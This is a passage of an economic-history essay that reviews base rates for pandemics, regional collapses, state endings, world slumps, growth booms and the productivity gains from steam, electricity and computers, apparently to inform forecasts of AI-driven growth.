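Marani and colleagues put the lifetime chance of a pandemic similar to COVID-19 at 38 percent. That figure belongs in the middle row, which covers a pandemic that nobody tried to control. Their numbers imply a chance of about 80 percent over a century for a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 actually was.

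The rate of outbreaks matters as much as the shape of the tail. At the rate around 1918, a pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would be expected roughly every 91 years. At the present rate, the interval is 400 years, but it would shrink to 127 if environmental change tripled the rate, as Marani and colleagues think possible. Their margin of error for the 400-year figure, 332 to 489 years, reflects only errors in historical death tolls, so the real uncertainty is much wider.

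These odds of extreme death tolls are a poor guide to the odds of an economic collapse. Plague in 1348 and COVID-19 in 2020 reduced output per person by amounts of the same order of magnitude, although plague killed a share of the people exposed to it that was hundreds of times larger.

### The Americas after 1492

The largest collapse in any region's total output probably happened in the Americas after Europeans arrived. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, estimate that 60.5 million people lived there in 1492 and that the population had fallen by about 90 percent a century later. Even if each survivor had produced twice as much as before, total output would have fallen by 80 percent. Conquest, forced labour and repeated epidemics make any such gain unlikely.

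Nobody took a census of the Americas before the epidemics, so researchers estimate the earlier population from later colonial counts, tribute payments, reported army sizes, baptisms, the number of houses or the extent of soils that farmers had enriched. Each method requires strong assumptions, such as how many people lived in a house or how many paid no tribute. Estimates for Mexico alone range from less than 3 million to more than 52 million people. Koch and colleagues combined 119 regional estimates, and the middle half of their results for the hemisphere ranges from 45 to 78 million.

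The size of the decline is also uncertain. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* gives a range of 75 to 95 percent and notes that researchers still don't know which diseases caused most of the deaths. Some populations were already shrinking when Europeans arrived. *Demographic History of Indigenous Populations in Mesoamerica Based on mtDNA Sequence Data* uses genetic evidence to date the start of the decline in Mesoamerica to a few hundred years before contact. For the American Southwest, *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* (Robinson, Bocinsky and colleagues, 2020) uses the number of surviving objects from each period, dated by radiocarbon and tree rings, as a rough measure of population. Radiocarbon dates from the Southwest and beyond suggest widespread collapses between 1300 and 1600.

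Ice cores are a more independent check. When farmers die and forest grows back over their fields, the trees take carbon dioxide out of the air, and Antarctic ice preserves bubbles of that air. One widely used core shows a sudden drop in carbon dioxide around 1610, which some researchers had linked to the depopulation of the Americas. King, Bauska and colleagues measured a new core and found a gradual decline from 1516 to 1670 instead (*Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact*, 2024). The sudden drop was probably an error in a few samples.

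The gradual decline still supports the idea that people abandoned a lot of farmland. But the scenarios that match it assume about 7 hectares of used land per person, while Koch and colleagues assume about 1. The ice records how much forest grew back, so it can't show how many people had worked the land. A cooler climate may also account for part of the decline.

In an article for the American broadcaster PRI (2019), Koch and colleagues put the deaths at 56 million, around 10 percent of the world's population. Spread over a century, that is about 0.1 percent a year, too few to show up in a count of sharp annual falls in world output.

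### States that ended and economies that shrank

Researchers can date the ends of states before 1800 much better than falls in output, so the first could serve as a rough substitute for the second. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis, the method doctors use to study the risk of death at each age, to 324 premodern states. According to the University of Exeter, where one of the researchers works, a state's risk of ending rose steeply for its first two centuries and then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports a similar pattern in Europe and the early Americas.

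An earlier study of 42 empires found that age did not affect an empire's risk of ending, which was the same at 20 years as at 200. The larger sample is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that individual states weaken with age. The levelling off could come from fragile states collapsing early and leaving the sturdier ones. Scheffer suspects that old states recover more slowly from shocks. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), he accepts that the statistics don't identify causes and that the pattern may not hold for modern states.

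For economic forecasting, the larger problem is that a state can end without an economic collapse. Luke Kemp, who also worked on the Scheffer study, describes a related collection of more than 440 states in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024). It counts a state as ended if its whole society breaks down, but also after a coup, a new dynasty or a change in the form of government. Kemp gives Rome's move from republic to empire as an example. Roman trade and cities flourished under the early emperors, so counting such ends as economic collapses would overstate the base rate. Kemp hopes to separate real collapses from changes of rulers in a later version.

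The end of the western Roman Empire was an economic collapse, at least in some regions. No one kept output figures, but archaeologists can follow the decline in what people made and threw away. In fifth-century Britain, people stopped using coins and potters stopped using the wheel. The city of Rome's population fell from several hundred thousand in 400 to probably fewer than 100,000 by the mid-sixth century.

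Parts of the western Roman economy seem to have been shrinking long before 476, when the last western emperor lost his throne. Lead pollution in Greenland's ice, much of it from Roman silver smelting, fell sharply around the Antonine Plague of 165 to 180. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, that plague killed 7.5 million people, or 3.7 percent of the world's population. Smelting was only one industry, so lead pollution can't be used to measure GDP. The eastern half of the empire stayed prosperous into the sixth century. Historians can be confident that the western economy shrank a great deal, but any percentage would be little more than a guess.

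### Falls in world output

Sharp falls in world output are rare. Barro and colleagues think the 1918 influenza may have been the world's worst economic shock since 1870, apart from the two world wars and the Great Depression. Annual figures for the whole world are patchy before 1950 and close to guesswork for the war years. The three peacetime slumps are easier to compare, though the first row of this table is still approximate.

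| Slump | Fall in world output | Fall in one badly hit country | World output back to its old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–32 | About 15% | United States, over 25% by 1933 | Mid-1930s |
| 2009 | 0 to 2% | Finland, 8% | 2010 |
| 2020 | About 3% | Spain, 11% | 2021 |

The 2009 figure is a range because it depends on how statisticians add countries together. At market exchange rates, world output fell by 1 to 2 percent. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries gives China and India more weight, and by that measure output barely changed. The world's population was growing by about 1 percent a year, so in both 2009 and 2020 output per person fell by about 1 percentage point more than total output.

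World slumps are milder than national ones mainly because countries don't all do badly at once. In 2009, the Chinese economy grew by about 9 percent while most rich economies shrank. In the early 1930s, the Soviet economy grew, and farmers in poor countries kept producing even when food prices collapsed.

Averaging across countries softens the effect of coups, debt crises and local wars on world growth, but it does much less to soften a shock that reaches every country in the same year. Suppose the world consisted of 20 equal economies, each with the standard deviation of 5.7 points that Barro and Ursúa found for national growth. The standard deviation of world growth would be 1.3 points if the countries' growth rates were uncorrelated, 3.3 points if every pair of countries had a correlation of 0.3, and 5.7 points if all were perfectly correlated.

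COVID-19 was the closest thing to such a shock since 1945, but China's economy grew by about 2 percent in 2020. The Black Death killed a far larger share of the people it reached, but it took years to spread. If Europe had a fifth of the world's population, the deaths there would have reduced the world's population by about 8 percent over five years, and world output by a similar amount or less.

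Since 1870, world output has fallen by more than 10 percent in peacetime only once, during the Depression. One such event in about 150 years is compatible with a true rate from once in 27 years to once in several thousand years. If world output also fell that far in both world wars, including them would raise the estimate to about once in 50 years.

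## How often have countries boomed, and what drove the fastest growth?

Booms are harder to count than collapses. Most economies grow in most years, so only unusually fast growth counts as a boom, and a single fast year may just be a rebound from a bad one. So economists have mostly counted periods when growth speeds up and stays fast for several years. These periods are common, but they usually end within about a decade. The fastest growth has come mainly from oil, recovery and war.

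### Growth accelerations

*Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) defines an acceleration as eight years in which GDP per person grows by at least 3.5 percent a year and at least 2 percentage points faster than before. Output must also end up above its earlier peak, which excludes pure recoveries.

"Growth Accelerations" found 83 accelerations in 110 countries between 1957 and 1992, excluding countries with fewer than a million people. An acceleration could have started in any of 3,097 country-years, so the base rate is 2.7 percent per country per year, or about one chance in four per decade. Sixty of the countries had at least one. On average, growth rose by 4.7 percentage points, enough to make output almost 40 percent higher after eight years than it would otherwise have been.

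Accelerations were more common in the poorest quarter of countries (a 3.4 percent chance per year) than in the richest quarter (2.0 percent). Those in rich countries were modest. For example, US growth per person rose from 0.9 to 3.9 percent a year in 1961.

Growth reached 10 percent a year in only two of the 83 accelerations. Botswana's growth averaged 11.7 percent a year from 1969, as diamond mining began. Haiti's 12.7 percent from 1990 is probably a data error, because World Bank figures show its output per person shrinking by 5 percent a year over the same period. Hausmann and colleagues could check 56 of their accelerations against World Bank data and found 46 of them there too, some with different starting dates.

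The count also depends on how long growth has to last. Requiring five years instead of eight gives 125 accelerations, and requiring ten gives 37. The definition can also miss gradual improvements. SUERF's *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations* points out that the definition finds no acceleration in India after the early 1990s, although India has grown impressively since then.

Hausmann and colleagues had little success in predicting growth accelerations. Only 14.5 percent of accelerations came during or soon after an economic liberalisation, and only 18 percent of liberalisations led to one. About half came with or after a change of political regime, but such changes are so common that only 14 percent led to an acceleration. When the researchers combined these factors with changes in export and import prices, their model gave the accelerations that happened an average probability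 of about 10 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the whole sample.

This weakens one common argument against a future boom, that nobody can identify what would cause it. It weakens the opposite argument, that a boom is likely because a cause can be identified, just as much, because most of the apparent causes in the data weren't followed by a boom. But the research covered reforms, prices and politics, mostly in developing countries, and didn't test whether new technologies predict accelerations.

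### How rapid growth ends

Fast growth in one decade only weakly predicts fast growth in the next. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) compared growth in GDP per person across adjacent decades since 1950, in up to 142 countries. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.36, so growth in one decade accounted for only 6 to 13 percent of the variation in the next. Because of this regression to the mean, countries that grow 5 percentage points faster than average in one decade grow, on average, only about 1.5 points faster in the next.

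Pritchett and Summers also list 28 episodes in which growth averaged more than 6 percent a year for at least eight years. The median episode lasted nine years, barely more than the minimum. Of the 21 that had ended by 2010, 19 ended in a slowdown, and median growth in the period that followed was 2.1 percent, close to the world average. None of the 28 averaged 10 percent a year, although Trinidad and Tobago came close with 9.8 percent from 2002. (Different data and dating methods explain why Botswana's growth looks slower here than in the earlier study.)

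The best-known growth miracles lasted unusually long.

| Country | Period | Growth in GDP per person, per year | Growth in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| South Korea | 1962–1982 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| South Korea | 1982–1991 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| China | 1977–1991 | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| China | 1991–2010 | 8.6% | Slower |

All three were catching up with richer countries. They could buy machines and copy methods that those countries had spent decades developing, and they moved millions of farm workers into factories. Both sources of growth run out as a country catches up. But Pritchett and Summers find that a country's income predicts a slowdown less well than its growth rate does. A country with China's 2011 income and average growth had a 4.5 percent chance of a sharp slowdown in a given year. At China's actual growth rate, the chance was 14.4 percent. Their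 main reason for expecting growth to slow is that "that is what rapid growth does." They describe a statistical regularity without identifying a mechanism that would have to apply to a new kind of boom.

Official figures imply that China's GDP per person grew by about 5.7 percent a year from 2013 to 2023. One of Pritchett and Summers's regressions had predicted 5.0 percent based on base rates, much closer than the 9.7 percent predicted by extrapolating from the 2000s. However, the International Monetary Fund's forecast of 6.5 percent for 2014 to 2018 was almost exactly right, so forecasters who knew about China's particular circumstances also did well.

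Booms also last longer than busts. Pritchett and Summers found that, excluding China and India, countries with above-average growth kept about 44 percent of their advantage over the next decade, while those with below-average growth kept only about 7 percent of their disadvantage.

### Years of 15 percent growth

Single years of very fast growth are easier to find than long booms. The table lists some of the countries whose total GDP grew by 15 percent or more in a year, grouped by the main cause.

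| Main cause | Country and years | Fastest year | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | Equatorial Guinea, 14 years between 1992 and 2008 | 150% (1997) | Output fell by 37% from 2012 to 2023 |
| Oil and gas | Guyana, 2020–24 | About 63% (2022) | Still growing quickly |
| Recovery from war | Libya, 2012, 2017 and 2021 | Roughly doubled (2012) | Output in 2024 about 30% below 2012 |
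| Recovery from war | Kuwait, 1993 | About 34% | Growth slowed |
| Recovery from the pandemic | Macao, 2021 and 2023 | 75% (2023) | Output in 2024 still below 2019 |
| Catch-up | China, 1984 | 15% | Decades of fast growth, mostly below 12% |
| War production | United States, 1941–43 | 19% (1942) | Output fell by 13% from 1944 to 1947 |
| Accounting | Ireland, 2015 and 2021 | 25% (2015) | Fast but erratic growth |

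Equatorial Guinea is the most extreme case. Income per person there fell during the 1980s, to $387 in 1989 at 2010 prices, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Equatorial Guinea*. Then foreign companies began producing oil and gas offshore. The yearly rates in Macrotrends' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Growth Rate 1981-2025* imply that the economy became about 80 times larger between 1991 and 2008, growing by an average of 30 percent a year. Explosive growth for the world as a whole is defined by the same rate, so the arithmetic of national accounts doesn't prevent an economy from growing that fast.

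The exact figures are doubtful. The regional central bank's series, which Trading Economics reproduces, shows growth of 95 percent in 1997 instead of 150 percent. With that lower figure, average growth would still be about 28 percent a year. The boom did less for living standards than for GDP. The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update 2025* (2025) estimates the poverty rate at 57 percent in 2024 and projects that the economy will keep shrinking as oil and gas production declines.

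Guyana's boom followed the same pattern. Oil production began in December 2019, and total output grew more than fivefold in the five years to 2024. Our World in Data's *Guyana’s oil-driven economy has seen the world’s fastest growth* ranks the country first for growth in GDP per person over the past decade. *The world’s fastest growing economy* (Rosales and Suarez, 2023) forecast growth of 27 percent in 2023 and 34 percent in 2024, but the economy grew faster, by about 34 and 44 percent.

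Both countries were tiny, and the capital, rigs and engineers they needed for the boom already existed elsewhere. Foreign companies brought these in and sold the oil to a world market thousands of times larger than the local economy. The world as a whole can't import capital or sell to outsiders, so these cases are weak evidence about how fast it could grow.

The recoveries are extreme mainly because they follow collapses. Libya has had three years of very fast growth since its 2011 civil war but is still poorer than it was in 2012. HistorySaid's *Countries with Highest GDP Growth 2025*, an aggregator's ranking of 187 countries, lists only South Sudan and Libya as growing by more than 15 percent in 2025. Both export oil, and war and political conflict had disrupted their production.

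Catch-up growth alone has hardly ever reached 15 percent. China passed it in 1984, during its early market reforms. Its official figures also exceed 15 percent in several years of the 1960s, but those years followed the famine of the Great Leap Forward or the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution. South Korea's growth peaked at just under 15 percent, in 1969 and 1973, and Japan's at around 13 percent.

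Ireland is the only rich economy in the table to have grown by more than 15 percent in peacetime without a collapse first. A few multinational companies moved patents and other assets to their Irish subsidiaries in 2015, so profits earned around the world counted as Irish output. Employment and consumer spending in Ireland rose by only a few percent. Anyone using GDP to detect a technological boom would have to rule out similar changes in where companies record their profits.

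### The United States from 1941 to 1943

The main case of very fast growth in a large frontier economy is the United States in the Second World War. Its GDP grew by 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942 and 17.0 percent in 1943, or 64 percent over the three years. GDP per person had already passed its 1929 peak by 1940, so this growth was more than a recovery from the Depression. It would have met the terms of MacAskill's wager on explosive growth.

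Nearly all the additional output was military. Defence spending rose from about 2 percent of GDP in 1940 to about 40 percent in 1943. With 1940 output set to 100, military output rose from about 2 to 66, while all other output stayed at about 98. Barro and Ursúa note that American consumption stayed fairly stable during the war. Private investment fell by more than half, and carmakers stopped building civilian cars in early 1942 so their factories could produce tanks, trucks and aircraft engines.

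Much of this growth came from putting idle people and factories to work. Unemployment fell from around 15 percent in 1940 to about 2 percent by 1943. Millions of women took paid jobs, people worked longer hours, and the pay of some nine million soldiers and sailors counted towards GDP. Factories also became more efficient. Shipyards cut the time to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, from more than 200 days to about 40.

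The growth rates are less precise than they look because weapons such as bombers had no market price. Statisticians valued them at what the government paid and then had to estimate how much of any change in cost was inflation. Price controls and rationing also made it difficult to adjust for inflation in civilian goods.

When the war ended, the government cancelled its orders. GDP fell by about 12 percent in 1946, but consumer spending rose by about the same percentage as factories went back to making cars and refrigerators.

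The war is good evidence that a large, advanced economy can physically reorganise itself fast enough to grow by 15 percent a year. Within about two years, Americans built new factories, retrained workers and switched whole industries to different products. The war is weaker evidence that such growth could last, because the country could bring its unemployed into work only once and the government was buying most of the new output regardless of cost.

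### Is the upper tail as fat as the lower one?

If disasters were much more extreme than booms, growth rates would be negatively skewed, with the most extreme values mainly below the average. In Barro and Ursúa's data, GDP growth is negatively skewed in 23 of 31 countries, but consumption growth is negatively skewed in only 11 of 20, close to the half expected by chance.

The upper tail of the historical record is therefore almost as fat as the lower one, but largely because of recoveries. A country that collapses in a war and then rebuilds adds extreme values to both tails, even if it never gets richer than it was before the war. Excluding recoveries, as the terms of MacAskill's wager do, would thin the upper tail and leave the lower one unchanged.

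Fagiolo and colleagues found a similar symmetry over much shorter periods. They studied monthly industrial production in the United States and 12 other rich countries from 1975 to 1998. Growth was slightly skewed towards large rises in six countries and towards large falls in seven. The US data still had fat tails after the researchers removed outliers and the tendency of one period's growth to carry over into the next. But a factory that closes for a month and then reopens produces a big fall and a big rise, so this symmetry shows very little about whether decades of extraordinary growth are as likely as depressions.

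Yearly growth rates also vary less among larger economies. In *Universal features in the growth dynamics of complex organizations*, Lee, Amaral and colleagues analysed yearly GDP growth in 152 countries from 1950 to 1992 and found that its standard deviation was proportional to GDP^−0.15, which makes it about 29 percent smaller in an economy ten times as large. Growth had fat tails even among countries of similar size, so the tails don't come only from mixing large countries with small ones.

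This effect is weak. If an economy consisted of many independent parts of equal size, the exponent would be −0.5, and an economy ten times as large would have a standard deviation 68 percent smaller. Diversification therefore protects large economies from extremes much less than it would if their industries rose and fell independently.

The US economy is more than 2,000 times larger than Equatorial Guinea's, and the formula predicts a standard deviation a little under a third as large. A count of country-years gives the two countries equal weight, which hides this difference. Guyana's 2022 boom was one of the most extreme on record, but it added less than a hundredth of a percentage point to world growth.

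### Fast growth at the frontier

Growth at the frontier has been very steady. Pritchett and Summers show that extending Denmark's growth rate from before the First World War, 1.9 percent a year, predicts its GDP per person in 2010 to within about 1 percent. Using their method for dating growth episodes, they find no lasting change in growth in the United States or France since 1950.

Some of this steadiness comes from choosing the countries in hindsight, since today's leaders are the ones that kept growing. A list of frontier economies drawn up in 1890 could reasonably have included Argentina, which was then about as rich as France or Germany. Choosing this way leaves out countries that later fell behind, but it wouldn't leave out a frontier country that had grown much faster than the others.

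US GDP grew by about 10 percent a year from 1933 to 1944, the closest any frontier economy has come to sustained double-digit growth. But that period runs from the bottom of the Depression to the peak of war production. From the previous peak in 1929, GDP grew by about 5 percent a year to 1944, and by about 3.4 percent a year to 1947, after the military orders had ended. Ireland had one of the fastest recent booms among countries that are now rich, with GDP per person growing by 6.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2002, but it started well behind the leaders and grew with the help of foreign companies.

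The base rate most relevant to AI is how often new technology has produced a decade of double-digit growth in a frontier economy. This has never happened since 1870. But frontier economies share their technologies, so twenty rich countries don't provide twenty independent tests. If the record amounts to about 15 independent decades, and such a boom had a 5 percent chance of occurring in each, there would still be a 46 percent chance of seeing none.

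## How much did steam, electricity and computers speed up growth?

The record of frontier economies since 1870 starts too late to include the industrial revolution, the event people most often compare with AI. Britain industrialised between about 1760 and 1860. Current estimates show its growth speeding up gradually over several decades and staying below 2.5 percent a year, not taking off suddenly as historians used to describe. Electricity and computers also added less to yearly growth than most people would guess. But these small gains lasted, and over two centuries they made rich countries many times richer.

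### English growth before and after 1760

*British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) estimates GDP by adding up the output of farms, industry and services. It estimates that English income per person grew by 0.20 percent a year from 1270 to 1700, mostly during the Black Death and in the second half of the seventeenth century, and that British income per person grew by 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870. Income per person takes about 350 years to double at the first rate and about 145 years at the second.

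Income per person can rise without better technology, for example after a plague or when people work more days. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to isolate productivity using wages and population. They used the Black Death to estimate how far wages fall as the population grows, and attributed any other change in wages to productivity. In 1630, English wages and population were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests little progress in between. Later in the seventeenth century, both began to rise. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860.

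The last figure depends on how Bouscasse and colleagues treat land. Before steam, producing energy took a lot of land, and coal-burning engines removed that limit. In their main estimate, an extra 1 percent of land raises output by 0.54 percent before 1760 but by only 0.29 percent by 1860. If they hold land's importance fixed, productivity growth after 1800 is 16 percent per decade. Output grew by the same amount either way, so the main estimate counts much of what most people would call technical progress as a change in the structure of the economy.

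*The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019) gives yearly growth rates for total output and output per hour worked.

| Period | British GDP growth per year | Growth in output per hour per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67% | 0.25% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85% | −0.01% |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48% | 0.46% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62% | 0.29% |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36% | 1.11% |
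| 1856–1873 | 2.38% | 2.06% |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86% | 1.06% |

The figures for hours are shaky, and a rival set implies that output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800. The GDP estimates are better. Forty years ago, economists thought that GDP had grown by 2.7 percent a year from 1800 to 1830, which fitted the idea of a take-off. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) explains that the older estimates used an unsuitable price index and gave the cotton industry far too much weight. Cotton and the other modernised industries produced 65 percent of the economy's productivity growth between 1780 and 1860 but made up only 29 percent of the economy. Domestic service, which was outside this group, hardly changed.

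Slow growth still greatly increased output over time. At the rates in the table, the British economy was about ten times larger in 1870 than in 1700. Crafts's figures imply that output per hour rose about eighteenfold between 1760 and 2016, even without counting any growth from 1913 to 1924 or from 1937 to 1950.

Forecasters who rely on counts of booms will overlook the industrial revolution, the most important change in growth on record, because Britain's average growth per person before 1914 never came close to the 3.5 percent a year that Hausmann and colleagues require for a boom. Anyone who expects "another industrial revolution" to bring growth of 15 percent a year is expecting much faster growth than the first one brought.

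### How much each technology contributed

Steam, electricity and information and communications technology (ICT) are the standard examples of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Economists estimate what each contributed with a method called growth accounting, which splits growth into two parts:

growth in output per hour = α × growth in capital per hour + growth in TFP

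Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, usually about a third. TFP, or total factor productivity, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In Britain from 1830 to 1856, capital per hour grew by 1.85 percent a year and α was 0.35, so capital contributed 0.65 percentage points of the 1.11 percent annual growth in output per hour. The remaining 0.46 points are TFP growth. Because TFP is calculated as a remainder, it includes better organisation and data errors as well as new technology.

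*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) applies the same method to a single technology. From 1850 to 1870, railway profits were 2.1 percent of British national income and railway capital per worker grew 5.9 percent a year, which contributed 0.12 percentage points a year to growth. Railway efficiency also rose 3.5 percent a year, and railways made up 4 percent of output, which added another 0.14 points, for a total of 0.26 points a year from railways.

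The table combines Crafts's estimates for steam with those that Crafts and Woltjer report for electricity and ICT.

| Technology | Period | Points of productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines and railways, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam engines and railways, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam engines and railways, Britain | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam engines and railways, Britain | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
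| Steam engines and railways, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–1929 | 0.14 to 0.37 |
| Electricity, United States | 1929–1941 | 0.20 |
| ICT, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| ICT, United States | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| ICT, United States | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

The higher figure for electricity in the 1920s includes an estimate of the gains from redesigning factories around it. For steam from 1870 to 1910, Crafts and Woltjer report a later estimate of 0.31 points. Even with these additions, computers contributed far more per year than steam or electricity ever did. Part of the gap arises because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality but have no equivalent adjustment for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adds just under 0.2 points a year to the figures for ICT.

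Economists have argued most about the effects of railways. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how much more it would have cost to move American goods in 1890 by water and wagon instead of by rail. He concluded that this difference, which he called the social saving, was less than 5 percent of national output. In 2016 the economists Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck revised his work on farm goods, using land values to measure what farmers gained from better access to markets. They found that without railways US farmland would have lost about 60 percent of its value, but the economy would have lost about 3 percent of output, only slightly more than Fogel's method gives for farm goods. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later found much larger gains when they studied factories and allowed for the economy's inefficient use of labour and capital.

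This dispute matters more for the level of output than for yearly growth. If railways raised output by 5 percent over the 60 years to 1890, they added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Even if output would have been a quarter lower without them, they added only about 0.5 points a year.

Growth accounting can't show how fast an economy would have grown without a technology. Without railways, investors would have put some of the money into canals or factories, so the true effect could be smaller than the measured one. It could also be larger, because the method mostly leaves out gains to other industries. Steamships, for instance, allowed countries to specialise and trade more. Crafts thinks such gains were negligible for steam before 1850 but may have been much more important afterwards. These gains would have to be many times larger than the measured contributions for any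 of these technologies to have produced double-digit growth.

### Why the gains came late

A new technology starts as a tiny part of the economy, so even rapid growth in its use adds little to overall growth. From 1800 to 1830, income from steam engines was 0.4 percent of British national income, and steam power per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of less than 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. Even if steam power per worker had grown by 50 percent a year, it would have added only 0.2 percentage points.

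Early steam engines were also poor value. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam only caught up with water as a source of power in British industry around 1830. Work that took 30 pounds of coal in earlier engines took 12.5 pounds in Watt's and 5 in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. High pressure required stronger boilers, and engineers didn't properly understand its advantages until physicists had worked out a theory of heat. In a Lancashire textile mill, the annual cost of one horsepower of steam was about £20 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870. Crafts first estimated that steam had its greatest effect about 80 years after Watt's engine, then changed this to about 100 years in the version published in 2004.

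Electricity was useful much sooner, but factory owners took decades to reorganise around it. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *Computer and Dynamo*, which compares the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator, to explain why computers seemed to have done so little for productivity.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories worked before electric power. A large steam engine turned steel shafts that ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. American manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883. For years, most of them replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts.

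In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery, according to David's figures in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Their share passed 50 percent around 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929. During the 1920s, more factories gave each machine its own motor, which removed the need for overhead shafts. These factories could use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of production, and change one department without stopping the others.

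Productivity rose sharply at the same time. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before the First World War, and by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

Electricity was only part of the cause of the surge in US manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Regional power companies replaced local monopolies and charged less, and firms were investing heavily in new plants. The United States also ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a reason to use labour more efficiently. David and Wright think the surge needed both the new technology and the new labour market. Manufacturing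 was a minority of the economy, so output per hour across the whole economy grew by only 2.4 percent a year in the 1920s.

The delay for computers was shorter than the debate at the time suggested. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts and Woltjer point out that ICT was already contributing more to growth than steam or electricity had at their peaks, although the microchip was invented only in 1959. ICT had its largest effect between 1995 and 2004, about 40 years after the microchip. Electricity took about as long to have its largest effect after the first power stations.

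### Steady American growth

US GDP per person grew by about 1.7 percent a year from 1820 to 2008, according to Angus Maddison's older figures. Growth averaged about 1.3 percent before 1870 and nearly 2 percent after. Railways, electricity, cars and computers all spread during this period, but none of them visibly raised the growth rate for long.

One explanation is that new technologies kept growth from fading. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has risen exponentially for about 80 years while growth in income per person has stayed constant. If each improvement takes more research than the last, an economy needs a stream of major inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. On this view, AI might prevent a slowdown, though a sufficiently powerful technology could still raise the trend growth rate.

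The other explanation is that individual technologies don't affect the trend. Something slower, such as the growth of education or research, determines the growth rate, and if one invention had failed, people would have put their effort into another. A forecaster who believes this should expect growth to stay near 2 percent with AI, unless AI changes whatever determines the rate.

US productivity has been less steady than GDP per person, which favours the first explanation. Output per hour grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1899 to 1909, by 3.3 percent from 1948 to 1973, and by 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1989. After 1973, GDP per person held up partly because more women took paid jobs, so the straight line on the chart is partly a coincidence. Britain gives a clearer reason not to assume that the trend will continue by itself. Its output per hour grew by only 0.07 percent a year from 2007 to 2016,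 after 2.1 percent a year over the previous twelve years.

Famous inventions don't explain periods of fast growth very well. Crafts and Woltjer report that industries built on the great inventions of the period, including electricity, the combustion engine and chemicals, produced only 38 percent of US TFP growth from 1899 to 1941. No single technology explains the surge after 1948 either. So it is hard to predict growth from a list of inventions, even in hindsight.

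### Manias, lost jobs and national collapses

No productive technology has clearly caused a national collapse by itself. Technologies have ruined investors and destroyed occupations, but total output usually kept growing.

British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, after a boom in which investors backed far more lines than the country needed. Companies still went on to build many of the lines, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. Railways made their largest contribution to growth in the two decades after the crash. GDP grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1830 to 1856, a period that includes both the boom and the crash. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *British business cycles, 1270-1870*, find that recessions tended to become smaller from about 1670, as the economy grew and diversified.

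The dot-com crash was similar. The Nasdaq share index, which contained many internet companies, fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. US GDP still grew by about 1 percent in 2001 and a little faster in 2002. ICT boosted productivity most from 1995 to 2004, a period that includes the crash.

The cases that come closest to being exceptions involve debt. Argentina and Australia borrowed heavily abroad in the 1880s, partly to build railways, and output per person fell by more than 10 percent in both countries when the lending stopped. But railways were only one use of the borrowed money, and land speculation and weak banks were at least as much to blame for the slump. The Great Depression also followed a boom in the shares of electricity and radio companies, but most economists blame bank failures and monetary policy for its depth, and US productivity grew quickly through the 1930s.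 A mania can help start a financial crisis, but the size of the loss seems to depend mostly on debt, banks and governments.

Displacement was slower and more lasting for the people affected. Britain had more than 200,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and fewer than 10,000 by the 1860s, and their wages collapsed as power looms spread. Britain's average real wages also stagnated for decades. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this to rapid population growth, not to the common explanation that technology enriched factory owners at workers' expense. Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Neither result shows that displaced weavers recovered their losses.

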